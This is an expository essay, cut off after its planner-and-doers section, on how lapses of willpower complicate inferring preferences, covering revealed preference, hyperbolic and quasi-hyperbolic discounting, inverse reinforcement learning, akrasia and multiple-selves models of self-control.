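# Multiple-selves models of self-control and the inference of preferences from lapses of willpower

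## Why is it hard to tell what people want from what they do?

People put off work they meant to do and return to habits they meant to give up. These are lapses, acts that go against a person's own earlier plan or considered judgement. Calling an act a lapse doesn't imply that it was a mistake. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have tried to explain why lapses happen. Some of their explanations focus on how people weigh the future against the present. Others, the multiple-selves models, treat one person as if they were several agents, either a far-sighted part and a short-sighted part or the person's successive selves from one day to the next. Lapses also make it harder to learn what people want by watching what they do. This is a problem for anyone who tries, including economists, who judge policies partly by whether people get what they prefer, and engineers who write algorithms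 that estimate people's preferences from their past choices.

Suppose a smoker decides to quit. At New Year she pays $300 for an eight-week programme and throws out her ashtrays. She lasts eleven days, then walks to the shop, buys a pack and smokes. By February she is smoking nine evenings in ten, and she keeps smoking even though she regrets it.

Her case is ordinary. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues found in *Adult Smoking Cessation* that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and that 53.3% had tried within the past year. Only 8.8% had recently succeeded, which meant staying off cigarettes for at least six months. These are survey answers, and some respondents may have said what sounded respectable. But our smoker also paid for help with her own money, while only 38.3% of the people who tried to quit used counselling or medication.

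### Three readings of the relapse

One view, called the preference reading here, is that people choose what they prefer, so her choice of the cigarette shows that she wants to smoke. The economist Murray Rothbard bluntly stated the principle that a person's actual choice shows what that person prefers, and called it "demonstrated preference", in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, an essay available from the Mises Institute. The view has some merit, since talking about quitting is easy and earns approval, whereas going to the shop took money and effort. But paying the $300 was a choice too. A defender can answer that her tastes changed in twelve days, or that she bought the programme to keep the peace at home. Either might be true, but the relapse alone is not evidence for either.

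On the error reading, she wants to quit, and smoking the cigarette was a failure to get what she wants. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, the person's actual interests. The two can differ. The paper describes four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after hire. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. It is hard to believe that the two groups differed that much in what they wanted for their retirement.

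Still, an employee who accepts a default may never have thought about it, whereas the smoker has thought a great deal about smoking and knows what cigarettes do. Anyone who calls her cigarette an error needs a reason, beyond the two purchases themselves, to think that paying for the programme reflects what she wants better than buying cigarettes does.

On the conflict reading, no single preference lies behind the smoker's behaviour. She wants to quit, she wants this cigarette, and she has never settled which matters more. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), held that an agent may "terminate deliberation and take decisions" without resolving the underlying conflicts. Beshears and colleagues describe a related case, an investor who agrees to an investment whenever the decision lies some way off but refuses whenever the money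 is due at once. They write that such a person has "two competing sets of revealed preferences". If the smoker is like this investor, there may be no fact about what she really wants until she makes up her mind.

It matters which reading is right, because a friend who accepts the preference reading will leave her alone with her cigarettes, while one who accepts the error reading will hide them. It is much less clear what a friend should do on the conflict reading.

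### Revealed preference

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. By the 1930s many had given up on measuring pleasure, but Paul Samuelson complained in a 1938 paper that their theory of the consumer still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to rebuild the theory from choices alone. The resulting method, revealed preference, treats a choice as evidence that the person preferred the chosen option to the available alternatives.

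The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* describes two steps for inferring preferences from shopping. The economist first uses prices and the shopper's spending to work out every bundle the shopper could have afforded. The bundle the shopper bought then counts as at least as good as every affordable bundle the shopper passed over. Suppose cigarettes cost $10 a pack, cinema tickets cost $10 each, and a man spends $50 on four packs and one ticket. Two packs and three tickets would also have cost $50, so he has revealed a preference for the first bundle over the second.

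Now suppose packs fall to $8, tickets rise to $12, and the man spends $52 on two packs and three tickets. Four packs and one ticket would have cost him only $44. By the same reasoning, he now prefers the second bundle to the first, so the economist can't tell which he prefers. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out such pairs of choices. If a person chooses X when Y is available, they must not choose Y on another occasion when X is available. A strong axiom extends the ban to chains of choices, so that someone who picks X over Y and Y over Z never picks Z over X.

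Consistency is the method's main requirement, but behaviour alone may not show whether a person is consistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that judging consistency requires something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. A stock example is the guest who would rather stay for tea than go home, but who goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. His choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but nobody who knows why he left would think him confused.

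The smoker's choices raise the same difficulty. She paid for a smoke-free January when she could also have chosen to smoke, and twelve days later she took the cigarette. If she was choosing between the same options both times, she violated the axiom, and we can't use revealed preference to determine what she wants. An economist can avoid this conclusion by dating the options, so that "a cigarette tonight, as seen tonight" differs from "a cigarette on the twelfth, as seen at New Year". She then hasn't violated the axiom. But if economists can always redescribe the options this way, no one's choices can ever violate the axiom, so it can't be used to detect inconsistency.

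Economists also disagree about what "prefers" means. Some treat preferences as no more than a summary of choices, so "she prefers smoking" adds nothing to the observation that she smokes. Others take a preference to be a state of mind, and a choice to be evidence of it that can mislead. Hédoin (2016), *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, raises a worry closer to the conflict reading, arguing that even the contemporary version of revealed preference theory has little room for incomplete preferences, or for a person who acts at more than one level of agency.

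### Utility, reward and time

When a person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can represent them with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the person prefers. Computer scientists usually work with a reward function instead, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent tries to collect a large total over time. With either function, anyone who adds up rewards that arrive on different dates has to decide how much the later ones count.

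The standard answer is exponential discounting. A reward that arrives t periods from now counts for δ^t of its full value, where δ, the discount factor, usually lies between 0 and 1. The value of a whole stream of rewards u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on is then

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

Suppose the smoker's discount factor is 0.9 per week. A cigarette tonight is worth 6 to her, and abstaining tonight brings a benefit that will be worth 10 when it arrives in four weeks. Tonight, that benefit is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56, so she prefers to abstain. Ten weeks earlier, the cigarette was worth 6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 2.09, and the benefit was worth 10 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 2.29, so she preferred to abstain then too. Each passing week multiplies both values by the same factor, so her ranking never changes.

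Under every form of discounting other than exponential, including the hyperbolic curve that many psychologists fit to human choices, a person's ranking of options can reverse merely because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restates this result, which goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955. A smoker who plans to abstain, learns nothing new in the meantime, and then smokes is therefore not an exponential discounter.

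Samuelson introduced the formula in 1937, in an article that was mainly about how to measure utility, as Fievet (2021) points out in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he disavowed any connection with welfare. Economists adopted the formula anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest. Earlier writers had come closer to describing the smoker's problem. In 1834 John Rae described how "the actual presence of the immediate object of desire" seizes a person's attention, but Samuelson's formula combined that motive with all the others in a single discount rate.

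### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the rewards and an algorithm works out how to collect them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function that the agent is pursuing.

For the smoker, the states are the situations she can be in, such as an evening with a pack in the drawer or an evening with none in the house. The actions are smoking and abstaining, and each action affects which state comes next. Her policy is the probability that she takes each action in each state. An observer can estimate her policy by watching her but can't see her rewards.

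The algorithm needs a behavioural model to infer the rewards from the policy. The programmer has to supply this model, which is an assumed map from reward functions to behaviour, and the algorithm then inverts it. The Bayesian version starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, computes how likely the observed actions would be if the person had those rewards and behaved as the model assumes, and raises or lowers the probabilities accordingly.

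The simplest behavioural model is a perfect maximiser, but real people slip, and one slip would force the algorithm to conclude that the slip was at least as good as anything else on offer. So researchers usually allow for mistakes with a softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(α × value of the action)

Here the value of an action includes the later rewards it leads to. The parameter α sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always choosing the better one. With α = 1 and abstaining worth one unit more than smoking, the smoker abstains on about 73% of evenings under this rule and smokes on the other 27%. An occasional cigarette would therefore not lead the algorithm to infer the wrong preference.

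But she smokes on 27 evenings out of 30. One hypothesis is that abstaining is worth one unit more to her than smoking, and the other is that smoking is worth one unit more than abstaining. Each evening she smokes multiplies the odds in favour of the smoking hypothesis by e, about 2.7, and each evening she abstains divides them by the same amount. After 30 evenings, the odds have grown by a factor of e²⁴, or roughly 26 billion. Unless the algorithm started with overwhelming confidence that she wants to quit, it now infers that she wants to smoke.

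Under softmax, the better action is always more likely, except at α = 0, the noisiest setting, where the two are equally likely. So no amount of noise would make a person who prefers to abstain smoke on most evenings. More data makes the problem worse, because the rule treats each evening's mistake as independent. Independent mistakes would average out over a month, but the effect of a temptation that returns every evening would not, because it pushes the same way each time.

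In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use nearly the same case, a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and note that a model might predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). When it is used for imitation, a wrong reward function does no harm if it helps to reproduce the behaviour, but when it is used to find out what someone prefers, the reward function itself has to be right. They also note that most IRL work assumes exponential discounting. An algorithm that assumes this cannot represent a plan that the smoker sincerely made and then abandoned merely because evening had come. It can only attribute her relapse to her rewards or to noise, and she smokes too often for noise to explain it.

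### Akrasia

Philosophers have argued about people like the smoker since Plato. They call what she does akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what would be best. The puzzle is why she smokes if she really thinks it better not to and nothing forces her. Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, denied that akrasia ever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) follows the argument into the twentieth century, when R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion. Hare held that when people are able to do otherwise, they must judge what they do to be best, so the smoker either could not help herself or was only paying lip service to other people's standards. This is close to the preference reading, with judgements in place of preferences. J. L. Austin replied that people often give in quite calmly, like a diner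 at a college high table who helps himself to two portions of ice cream without any loss of control. Donald Davidson showed that akrasia seems to conflict with two principles that both look true. If people judge one action better than another, they want to do it more; and if they want to do it more and believe themselves free to do either, they will do it if they intentionally do either one. Together these seem to leave no room for akrasia. Davidson still thought it "absolutely certain" that akratic actions occur, and he tried to explain them by distinguishing the judgement that it would be better not to smoke from the judgement that it would be better, all things considered, not to smoke.

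## How can a discount curve produce procrastination?

Davidson's puzzle concerns someone who judges one act better while doing another. Economists mostly study an easier case, in which the judgement and the act come at different times. At New Year the smoker ranks abstaining above smoking, but on the twelfth evening she reverses that ranking and smokes. If that is what happened, she never acted against her preference at the time. The change in her ranking still needs explaining, because she had learned nothing new.

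### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans stable

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced such changes to how people weight the future. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, which is as good a reason in March as it is the day before. He may also care more about the champagne as the day approaches, merely because it is closer. A discount function describes this second kind of weight, which depends on how near the date is and so changes as time passes.

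Suppose the man decides in 1956 how to divide some money between 1957 and 1958. His decision depends on how much weight he gives a reward two years away relative to one a year away. In 1957 he can reconsider, and his decision then depends on how much weight he gives a reward a year away relative to an immediate one. If the two ratios differ, he will prefer a different division and drop his 1956 plan.

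For a person to still prefer their original plan whenever they review it, whatever the plan, each extra year of delay must multiply the weight they give to a future outcome by the same number, which only exponential discounting does. Strotz called this the "harmony case".

Strotz thought most people start out with a discount function that gives too much weight to the near future, and that parents and social pressure train some of them out of it. He pointed to resolutions that begin "starting next" month, and to the US Army's custom of giving volunteers a furlough from the day they enlisted, which attracted men who wanted the army's security but not right away. He called the habit of putting off unpleasant jobs until tomorrow the "mañana effect".

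### Two curves that cross

Strotz didn't commit to a particular function. Psychologists later settled on the hyperbola, which gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1+kt). A larger k means steeper discounting.

The smoker again chooses between a cigarette worth 6 and a benefit worth 10 that arrives four weeks later, but her discount curve is now a hyperbola with k = 0.2 per week instead of an exponential.

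| When she compares them | Value of the cigarette | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks before | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| Eleven days before | 4.57 | 4.73 |
| One week before | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| That evening | 6.00 | 5.56 |

At New Year, eleven days before the cigarette, she sincerely plans to abstain. The two curves cross a week before the cigarette, and after that she prefers to smoke. They cross because the hyperbola is steep at first and then flattens out. The first week of delay takes about 17% off a reward's value, while moving it from ten weeks away to eleven takes off only about 6%. When both rewards are far away, the four-week gap between the cigarette and the benefit has little effect, so she prefers the larger reward. On the evening she smokes, the gap falls on the steepest part of the curve and lowers the benefit's value enough that she prefers the cigarette.

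If the benefit had been worth 11 instead of 10, its discounted value that evening would have been 6.11, and she would have kept her plan. Hyperbolic discounting overturns a plan only when the nearer reward is large enough to be preferred once it is close, but too small to be preferred from a distance.

### Pigeons and rats

The hyperbolic discount curve came from animal experiments. According to Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein found that subjects divide their time between two streams of reward in proportion to how frequent, large and immediate each stream's rewards are. If a reward's value is proportional to its immediacy, it falls roughly as one over the delay. Ainslie applied this rule to single choices between a small early reward and a large late one, and concluded that preferences should reverse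 as the early reward drew near.

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested the idea on six hungry pigeons. Pecking one key gave two seconds of access to food after a delay D, and pecking the other gave four seconds of access after D plus four seconds. When D was 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the small reward. As the experimenters lengthened D, every bird switched to the large reward before D reached eight seconds. When they shortened D again, four birds returned to the small reward and two kept choosing the large one.

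A hyperbola predicts the first switch, and a single exponential curve rules it out because the gap between the rewards was always four seconds. The two birds that never switched back are harder to explain with a hyperbola, though they may have acquired a habit after months of choosing the large reward. Each bird faced separate choices at different delays, so the result shows that the curve has the right shape to overturn plans, but no bird was observed revising one.

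James Mazur, another psychologist, devised a more exact test of the curve's shape. The experimenter fixes the delay to a small reward and adjusts the delay to a large one until the animal chooses each about equally often, then repeats this with other fixed delays. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* explains the logic. Under exponential discounting, adding a second to one delay always requires adding a second to the other, so a graph of the matching delays has a slope of 1 regardless of the rewards' sizes. Under hyperbolic discounting, the slope equals the ratio of the large reward to the small one. If the large reward is three times the small one, each second added to the small reward's delay requires adding three to the large reward's. Mazur and Biondi, in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, ran the test with ratios from 3:2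 to 3:1 and found slopes that rose with the ratio in both species. They also estimated that value may fade four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons.

Pigeons will put off work even when the delay means more of it. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* (Zentall, 2021) describes an experiment in which Mazur let pigeons choose between making 5 pecks after 6 seconds and making a larger number after 20 seconds. They accepted up to 30 pecks to postpone the work by 14 seconds. While they waited, food arrived now and then whatever they did, and the pecking interrupted it. The birds may therefore have put off pecking to keep the food coming rather than because they disliked pecking itself, much as a student puts off a term paper to stay with friends. Mazur's *Procrastination by pigeons with fixed-interval response requirements* reports the same preference for a larger,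 later requirement with a different kind of task.

### The economists' version

Economists seldom use the hyperbola itself. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, a 1997 article, used a simpler function that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 to model transfers between generations:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, δ is the ordinary long-run discount factor, and β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now. In lecture slides, Laibson (2018) sets β at 1/2 and δ at 1, so the present counts in full and every later date counts half. A person therefore gives Tuesday and Wednesday equal weight on Monday, but on Tuesday gives Tuesday twice as much weight as Wednesday. Suppose a job takes 6 units of effort on Tuesday and brings 8 units of benefit on Wednesday. On Monday it looks worth doing, at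 −3 + 4 = 1. On Tuesday it is worth −6 + 4 = −2, so the person puts it off.

The β is there because exponential discounting can't represent even mild impatience over a day without implying extreme impatience over a year. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) consider someone who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, a year's delay would reduce a reward to 0.99^365, or under 3%, of its value, and nobody is that impatient. With β at 0.99 and δ close to 1, the 1% reduction applies only once, and further delay reduces the reward's value only slightly.

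Some proponents of the β, δ form concede that economists chose it largely because it is easy to work with, but they now think it also describes people better than the hyperbola does, since most of the bias is towards the present moment. When experimenters delay even the earlier payoff slightly, they often find almost no departure from exponential discounting. The β, δ form predicts this, whereas a hyperbola predicts that some departure should remain. But the short delay also removes two other reasons for preferring money now, that promises can fail and that collecting a payment later is a nuisance. We would therefore also expect this result if some subjects had no bias towards the present and merely distrusted the experimenter. Ainslie objects to the β, δ form for a different reason. When day-to-day discounting is steep, the hyperbola gives distant rewards much more weight than this form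 does, and his theory of willpower depends on that extra weight.

### Four Saturdays

A person whose rankings will change may or may not foresee the change. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin worked out how much this foresight matters, using the example of someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday and has four weeks to write a report for work. Writing the report means missing that week's film. The first week's film is mediocre and worth 3, the second is good and worth 5, the third is great and worth 8, and the fourth, which stars Johnny Depp, is worth 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it, so only the missed film matters. Again β is 1/2 and δ is 1.

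Someone with no present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the mediocre film.

A naive agent expects to keep to today's plan. If he writes the report on the first Saturday, he misses a film worth 3 now. If he waits a week, he misses one worth 5, which at half weight feels like 2.5. He goes to the cinema, intending to write next week. On the second Saturday he compares 5 now with half of 8, or 4, and goes again. On the third he compares 8 with half of 13, or 6.5, and goes again. The fourth Saturday is the last, so he writes the report and misses the Depp film, which he had never planned to do. An observer who applied revealed preference to his Saturdays would conclude that he minded missing the Depp film least.

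A sophisticated agent has the same tastes but predicts her own behaviour correctly, so she works backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would go to the cinema, because 6.5 is less than 8. If she skipped the report on the second Saturday, she would therefore miss the Depp film, which from there counts as 6.5. She would lose only 5 by writing that day, so she knows she would write. On the first Saturday, waiting means losing half of 5, which is less than the 3 she would lose by writing. She sees the mediocre film and writes the report on the second Saturday. O'Donoghue and Rabin define procrastination as waiting when someone with the same tastes but no present bias would act, so she has still procrastinated, but only by a week.

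Foresight can also make things worse. Suppose the same people have a coupon for a single film, so that the film is an immediate reward. Someone without present bias waits for the Depp film. The naive agent also plans to wait, but uses the coupon on the third Saturday, when 8 now is worth more than half of 13. The sophisticated agent knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would compare 5 now with half of 8 and give in then. Knowing this too, on the first Saturday she compares 3 now with half of 5 and uses her coupon on the mediocre film. A smoker who is sure she will relapse by Friday may reason the same way and smoke on Tuesday.

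In another of their examples, a person has to write a paper by Sunday night. Writing it on Friday means missing a basketball game worth 3 and produces a paper worth 12. Writing it on Saturday means missing a college football game worth 8, and writing it on Sunday means missing a professional game worth 13, but the paper is worth 18 on either day. Saturday is best, with a net gain of 10. But a sophisticated agent foresees that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday, earlier than someone with no present bias would. She looks diligent, and an observer couldn't tell from the date alone that she has a self-control problem.

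### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate use a shorter example, with the hyperbola d(t) = 1/(1+t), to define these agents for inverse reinforcement learning. A person can go home or buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. After buying it, the person can go home, which has a reward of 0, or exercise, which has a reward of −16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later.

At the start, exercise is one step away and its benefit two steps away, so the whole plan is worth

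−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1

Going home is worth 0, so buying and then exercising is the best plan. Once the person has bought the membership, exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for going home.

A naive agent buys the membership and never uses it, because at each step it takes the first action in the plan that looks best without asking whether it will carry out the rest. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home after buying, losing 1 and getting nothing, so it doesn't buy. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, because it keeps to its initial ranking even though its current weights now make exercising the worse option. The definition leaves open how a person could do this. Under exponential discounting all three agents behave alike, because the initial ranking never changes.

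All three have the same rewards, yet one exercises, one wastes the fee and one stays away. The agent that stays away also behaves just like someone who gets nothing out of exercise. Sometimes different agents do the same thing. On the first Saturday, the best plan by the filmgoer's weights is to write the report on the second Saturday, so a resolute agent would write it then, as the sophisticated one would. An observer therefore has to make assumptions about a person's foresight and resolve, as well as their discount curve, before inferring a reward from what they did.

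O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are somewhere between naive and sophisticated. Someone who predicts hundreds of times that their diet will start tomorrow can't be fully sophisticated. But some people restrict their own future choices, which a fully naive person would see no reason to do. The smoker who threw out her ashtrays apparently expected to be tempted, but she might have kept the $300 if she had foreseen her relapse.

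### Hyperbolic curves without impatience

People can produce the same curve without having a taste for whatever comes soon, though it is natural to read the curve as that taste.

One explanation is risk. If a promised reward has only a 60% chance of still being there when its date arrives, it is sensible to value it at 60%, as Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains. With a known, constant hazard rate λ, the chance that the reward survives until time t is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting. Peter Sozou observed in 1998 that people usually don't know the hazard rate. Suppose their uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are likelier than high ones. The average chance of survival is then

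∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1+kt), taken over all λ from 0 upwards,

which is exactly the hyperbola. The curve flattens because a reward that is still there after a long time was probably never in much danger, so a further week adds little risk.

If this is why someone takes the smaller, earlier reward, the choice is neither weak nor mistaken. It fits the preference reading, provided the observer takes the person's beliefs about risk into account. Uncertain hazards can therefore explain why people choose differently between near and distant offers, but not why someone who learns from the wait would abandon a plan. Suppose the smoker's k of 0.2 reflects her uncertainty about a weekly hazard, and she plans ten weeks ahead. If the benefit is still on offer when the evening comes, she has learned that the hazard is probably lower than she feared. By Bayes' rule her k falls to 0.2/(1 + 0.2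 × 10), or about 0.067. The benefit four weeks away is now worth about 7.9 to her, well above the cigarette's 6, and she abstains as planned. Her ranking would have reversed only if she had ignored those ten weeks and judged the hazard afresh, which would be an error in her beliefs.

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, get the hyperbola from imperfect foresight. Their agents are perfectly patient and value a reward next year as much as the same reward today. But they have to imagine what future rewards will be like, and the further off a reward is, the blurrier the picture. An agent who simulates a reward worth u at delay t gets a signal

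s = u + noise, where the variance of the noise is σ²t

and combines it with a prior belief about rewards of that type, which has mean μ and variance σᵤ². The best estimate is

μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1+αt) and α = σ²/σᵤ²

When μ is zero, the agent on average values the reward at D(t) × u, exactly as if it discounted hyperbolically. The distant reward seems small because the agent reasonably puts little trust in its vague picture of that reward.

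With α = 0.2 and μ = 0, the model gives the smoker's numbers in the table above. Ten weeks ahead, she sees both rewards dimly, but the larger one still looks larger on average. On the evening itself, she sees the cigarette clearly and the benefit dimly, so a benefit of 10 looks like 5.56, and she smokes. Here her ranking reverses without any change in her tastes. She also doesn't ignore anything she has learned, so the model doesn't have the gap that Sozou's has. Gabaix and Laibson compare her to a driver who underestimates a pothole, swerves too late and crashes. The crash wouldn't show that the driver cared too little about the future.

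This supports the error reading, though the error is innocent. The smoker wants the benefit more than the cigarette, and she makes the best use of what she can foresee, but she underestimates the benefit. Such an agent has no wish to restrict its later choices, because it expects to see more clearly when the time comes. A better view of the future would help, and Gabaix and Laibson predict that people will seem less impatient when they have more experience of a decision or more time to think about it, and more impatient when they are distracted. A fixed taste for early rewards would not explain the results of an experiment they cite by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden. Monkeys discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the same delays came in a task that resembled foraging.

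The smoker fits their model less well. Long experience should have given her a clearer picture of how she will feel the next morning, and throwing out the ashtrays looks like an attempt to make smoking harder. If her discount curve instead reflects her tastes, she can know exactly what the benefit of abstaining is worth and still smoke. Her New Year ranking and her evening ranking would then both be her own, as the conflict reading holds, and an observer could not determine from the curve alone which one to count as what she wants.

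## What changes if a person is modelled as two selves?

A discount curve shows when the smoker will change her mind, but it leaves out her struggle to stop herself. At New Year she threw out her ashtrays, much as she might have thrown out her husband's if he had been trying to quit. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed studying people who want to stop themselves from doing something as if each were two people, because they use many of the methods they would use to stop someone else.

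### Egonomics

*Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling, 1978) describes smokers who behave like two people, one who wants clean lungs and one who adores tobacco. The first is usually in charge, but the second can spoil the first's plans by taking over only occasionally.

In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling gives an example from his childhood. After seeing a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, he decided to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. A warm boy made that decision. In the night a cold boy woke, too cold to fetch the blanket, cursed the warm boy and resolved to put the blanket back the next day. But at the next bedtime the boy was warm again and left it off. The cold boy's resolutions kept failing, even though it was the warm boy who was trying to improve himself.

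People's wants change all the time without putting one self in conflict with another. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, compares two travellers who both expect to want to watch a late film. One asks for a hotel room with a television. The other asks for a room without one, and would pay extra for it. The first traveller weighs his changing wants impartially, as economists assume people do when they add up a lifetime's rewards in one discounted sum. The second has no self that weighs them impartially. Whichever self is in charge has strong views about what should happen when the other takes over, so Schelling thought economists should model the two selves as players in a strategic game.

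Most of the tactics one self can use against the other are commitment devices, steps taken in advance that remove a later option or make it less attractive. *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (Schelling, 1984) lists about a dozen. A person can keep no liquor in the house, or hand the car keys to a friend. A smoker can promise $100 to a political candidate he despises for any cigarette he smokes without 24 hours' notice. The notice period gives the self that wants to quit time to return. Schelling knew of people who let themselves smoke whenever they liked, provided they waited a few hours first, and who almost always changed their minds before the time was up.

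He also recommended bright lines, rules so clear that nobody can argue their way around them, such as a limit of zero. He had learned this from experience. For a time he allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal, which led to tortured reasoning on Thanksgiving afternoon and to many token sandwiches, eaten on the way home from skiing so that they would count as the meal.

Schelling's idea of commitment came from his earlier work on bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls having the idea as a graduate student that a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by giving up freedom. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) retells one of his examples. A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000, but makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller now has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.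 Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence and, after joining a scientific committee on substance abuse in 1976, to smokers and dieters.

The analogy is useful but loose. The buyer's bet works only if the seller hears of it and believes it, whereas an empty cigarette drawer works even on a smoker who has forgotten why she emptied it. Countries often bluff each other, but a person can hardly bluff herself, because it is hard to hide a packet and forget where it is. The buyer can also rely on a court, whereas nobody can make a legally binding promise to themselves. In America, a guest who has begged a weight-loss camp to keep him until he is thin can still leave before then.

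Schelling was never sure whether the law should help people bind their future selves. The wrong self might go to court first and bind the other. Or someone who has bound himself never to smoke again might learn that he is dying of something else and no longer has much reason to abstain.

If a person is modelled as two selves, even a friend may not know which self to side with. Schelling describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop, though he knows what an untreated wound would do to him. Schelling first thought this an easy case, because he would have thanked anyone who did the same for him. Then he noticed that he was saying so with no hot iron near him. He concluded that he could no more weigh the pain against the years of life for himself than he could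 for two different people, and that he was simply taking sides. He also pointed out that he wrote about staying in bed only when he was up, so nobody represented the self that might have preferred to stay there.

Usually only one of the two selves plans ahead and tries to thwart the other, who thinks only of the present episode. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed treating the one who plans as the authentic self. This gives the expected answer for the smoker but a worse one for a girl who is starving herself to be thin, since she may plan every meal with great care. Schelling thought that "both selves can be authentic", in which case the friend has to decide how to treat both fairly.

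### The planner and the doers

Schelling's selves take turns, and neither has any authority over the other. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), Shefrin and Thaler made one self permanent. They were answering Strotz, who had argued that people who foresee a change in their preferences should bind themselves in advance. Suppose a man shopping at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner, but knows that by dinner time he will want meat. It isn't obvious that he should buy the fish. But a man who orders too much whenever he is hungry and can smell the kitchen clearly should telephone his order at three instead, if he can. Both men can predict that their preferences will change, so a predictable change isn't enough to make binding oneself sensible. The second man also thinks that his afternoon judgement is the better one, which Strotz's discount function cannot represent.

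Shefrin and Thaler made a place for it. They divided a person who lives for T periods into T doers, one for each period, and a single planner. Doer t decides how much to spend in period t, written cₜ, and cares only about the enjoyment this brings at the time, Zₜ(cₜ). More spending always brings more enjoyment, though each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The planner cares about the person's whole life. If Y is everything the person will ever earn, the planner wants to

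maximise V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T), subject to c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ Y

But the planner doesn't do the spending. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend it all, leaving nothing for later doers. The Nobel committee notes in *Richard H. Thaler* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017), its background paper to Thaler's prize, that Strotz's conflict is between selves who exist at different times, while the planner and the doer exist at the same time.

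The planner has two ways to restrain a doer. One is to change the doer's incentives, which Shefrin and Thaler represent by a number θ that we can think of as guilt. At θ = 0 the doer spends freely. As θ rises, the doer enjoys each dollar of spending less, and eventually stops before the money runs out. They assume that guilt can't restrain the doer without also reducing the doer's total enjoyment. The other way is to impose a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, which limits how much the doer can spend but doesn't make the spending less enjoyable.

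Suppose a man has $100 for two evenings out, and spending c dollars in an evening gives him √c units of enjoyment. The planner wants the largest total over both evenings. Guilt takes away θ units for every dollar spent on the first evening, so the first doer spends the amount that maximizes √c − θc. At that amount, guilt cancels exactly half of his enjoyment.

| How the planner restrains the first doer | First evening | Second evening | Total enjoyment |
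|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $100 | $0 | 10.0 |
| By guilt, with θ at its best level of about 0.11 | $20 | $80 | 11.2 |
| By a rule of $50 an evening | $50 | $50 | 14.1 |

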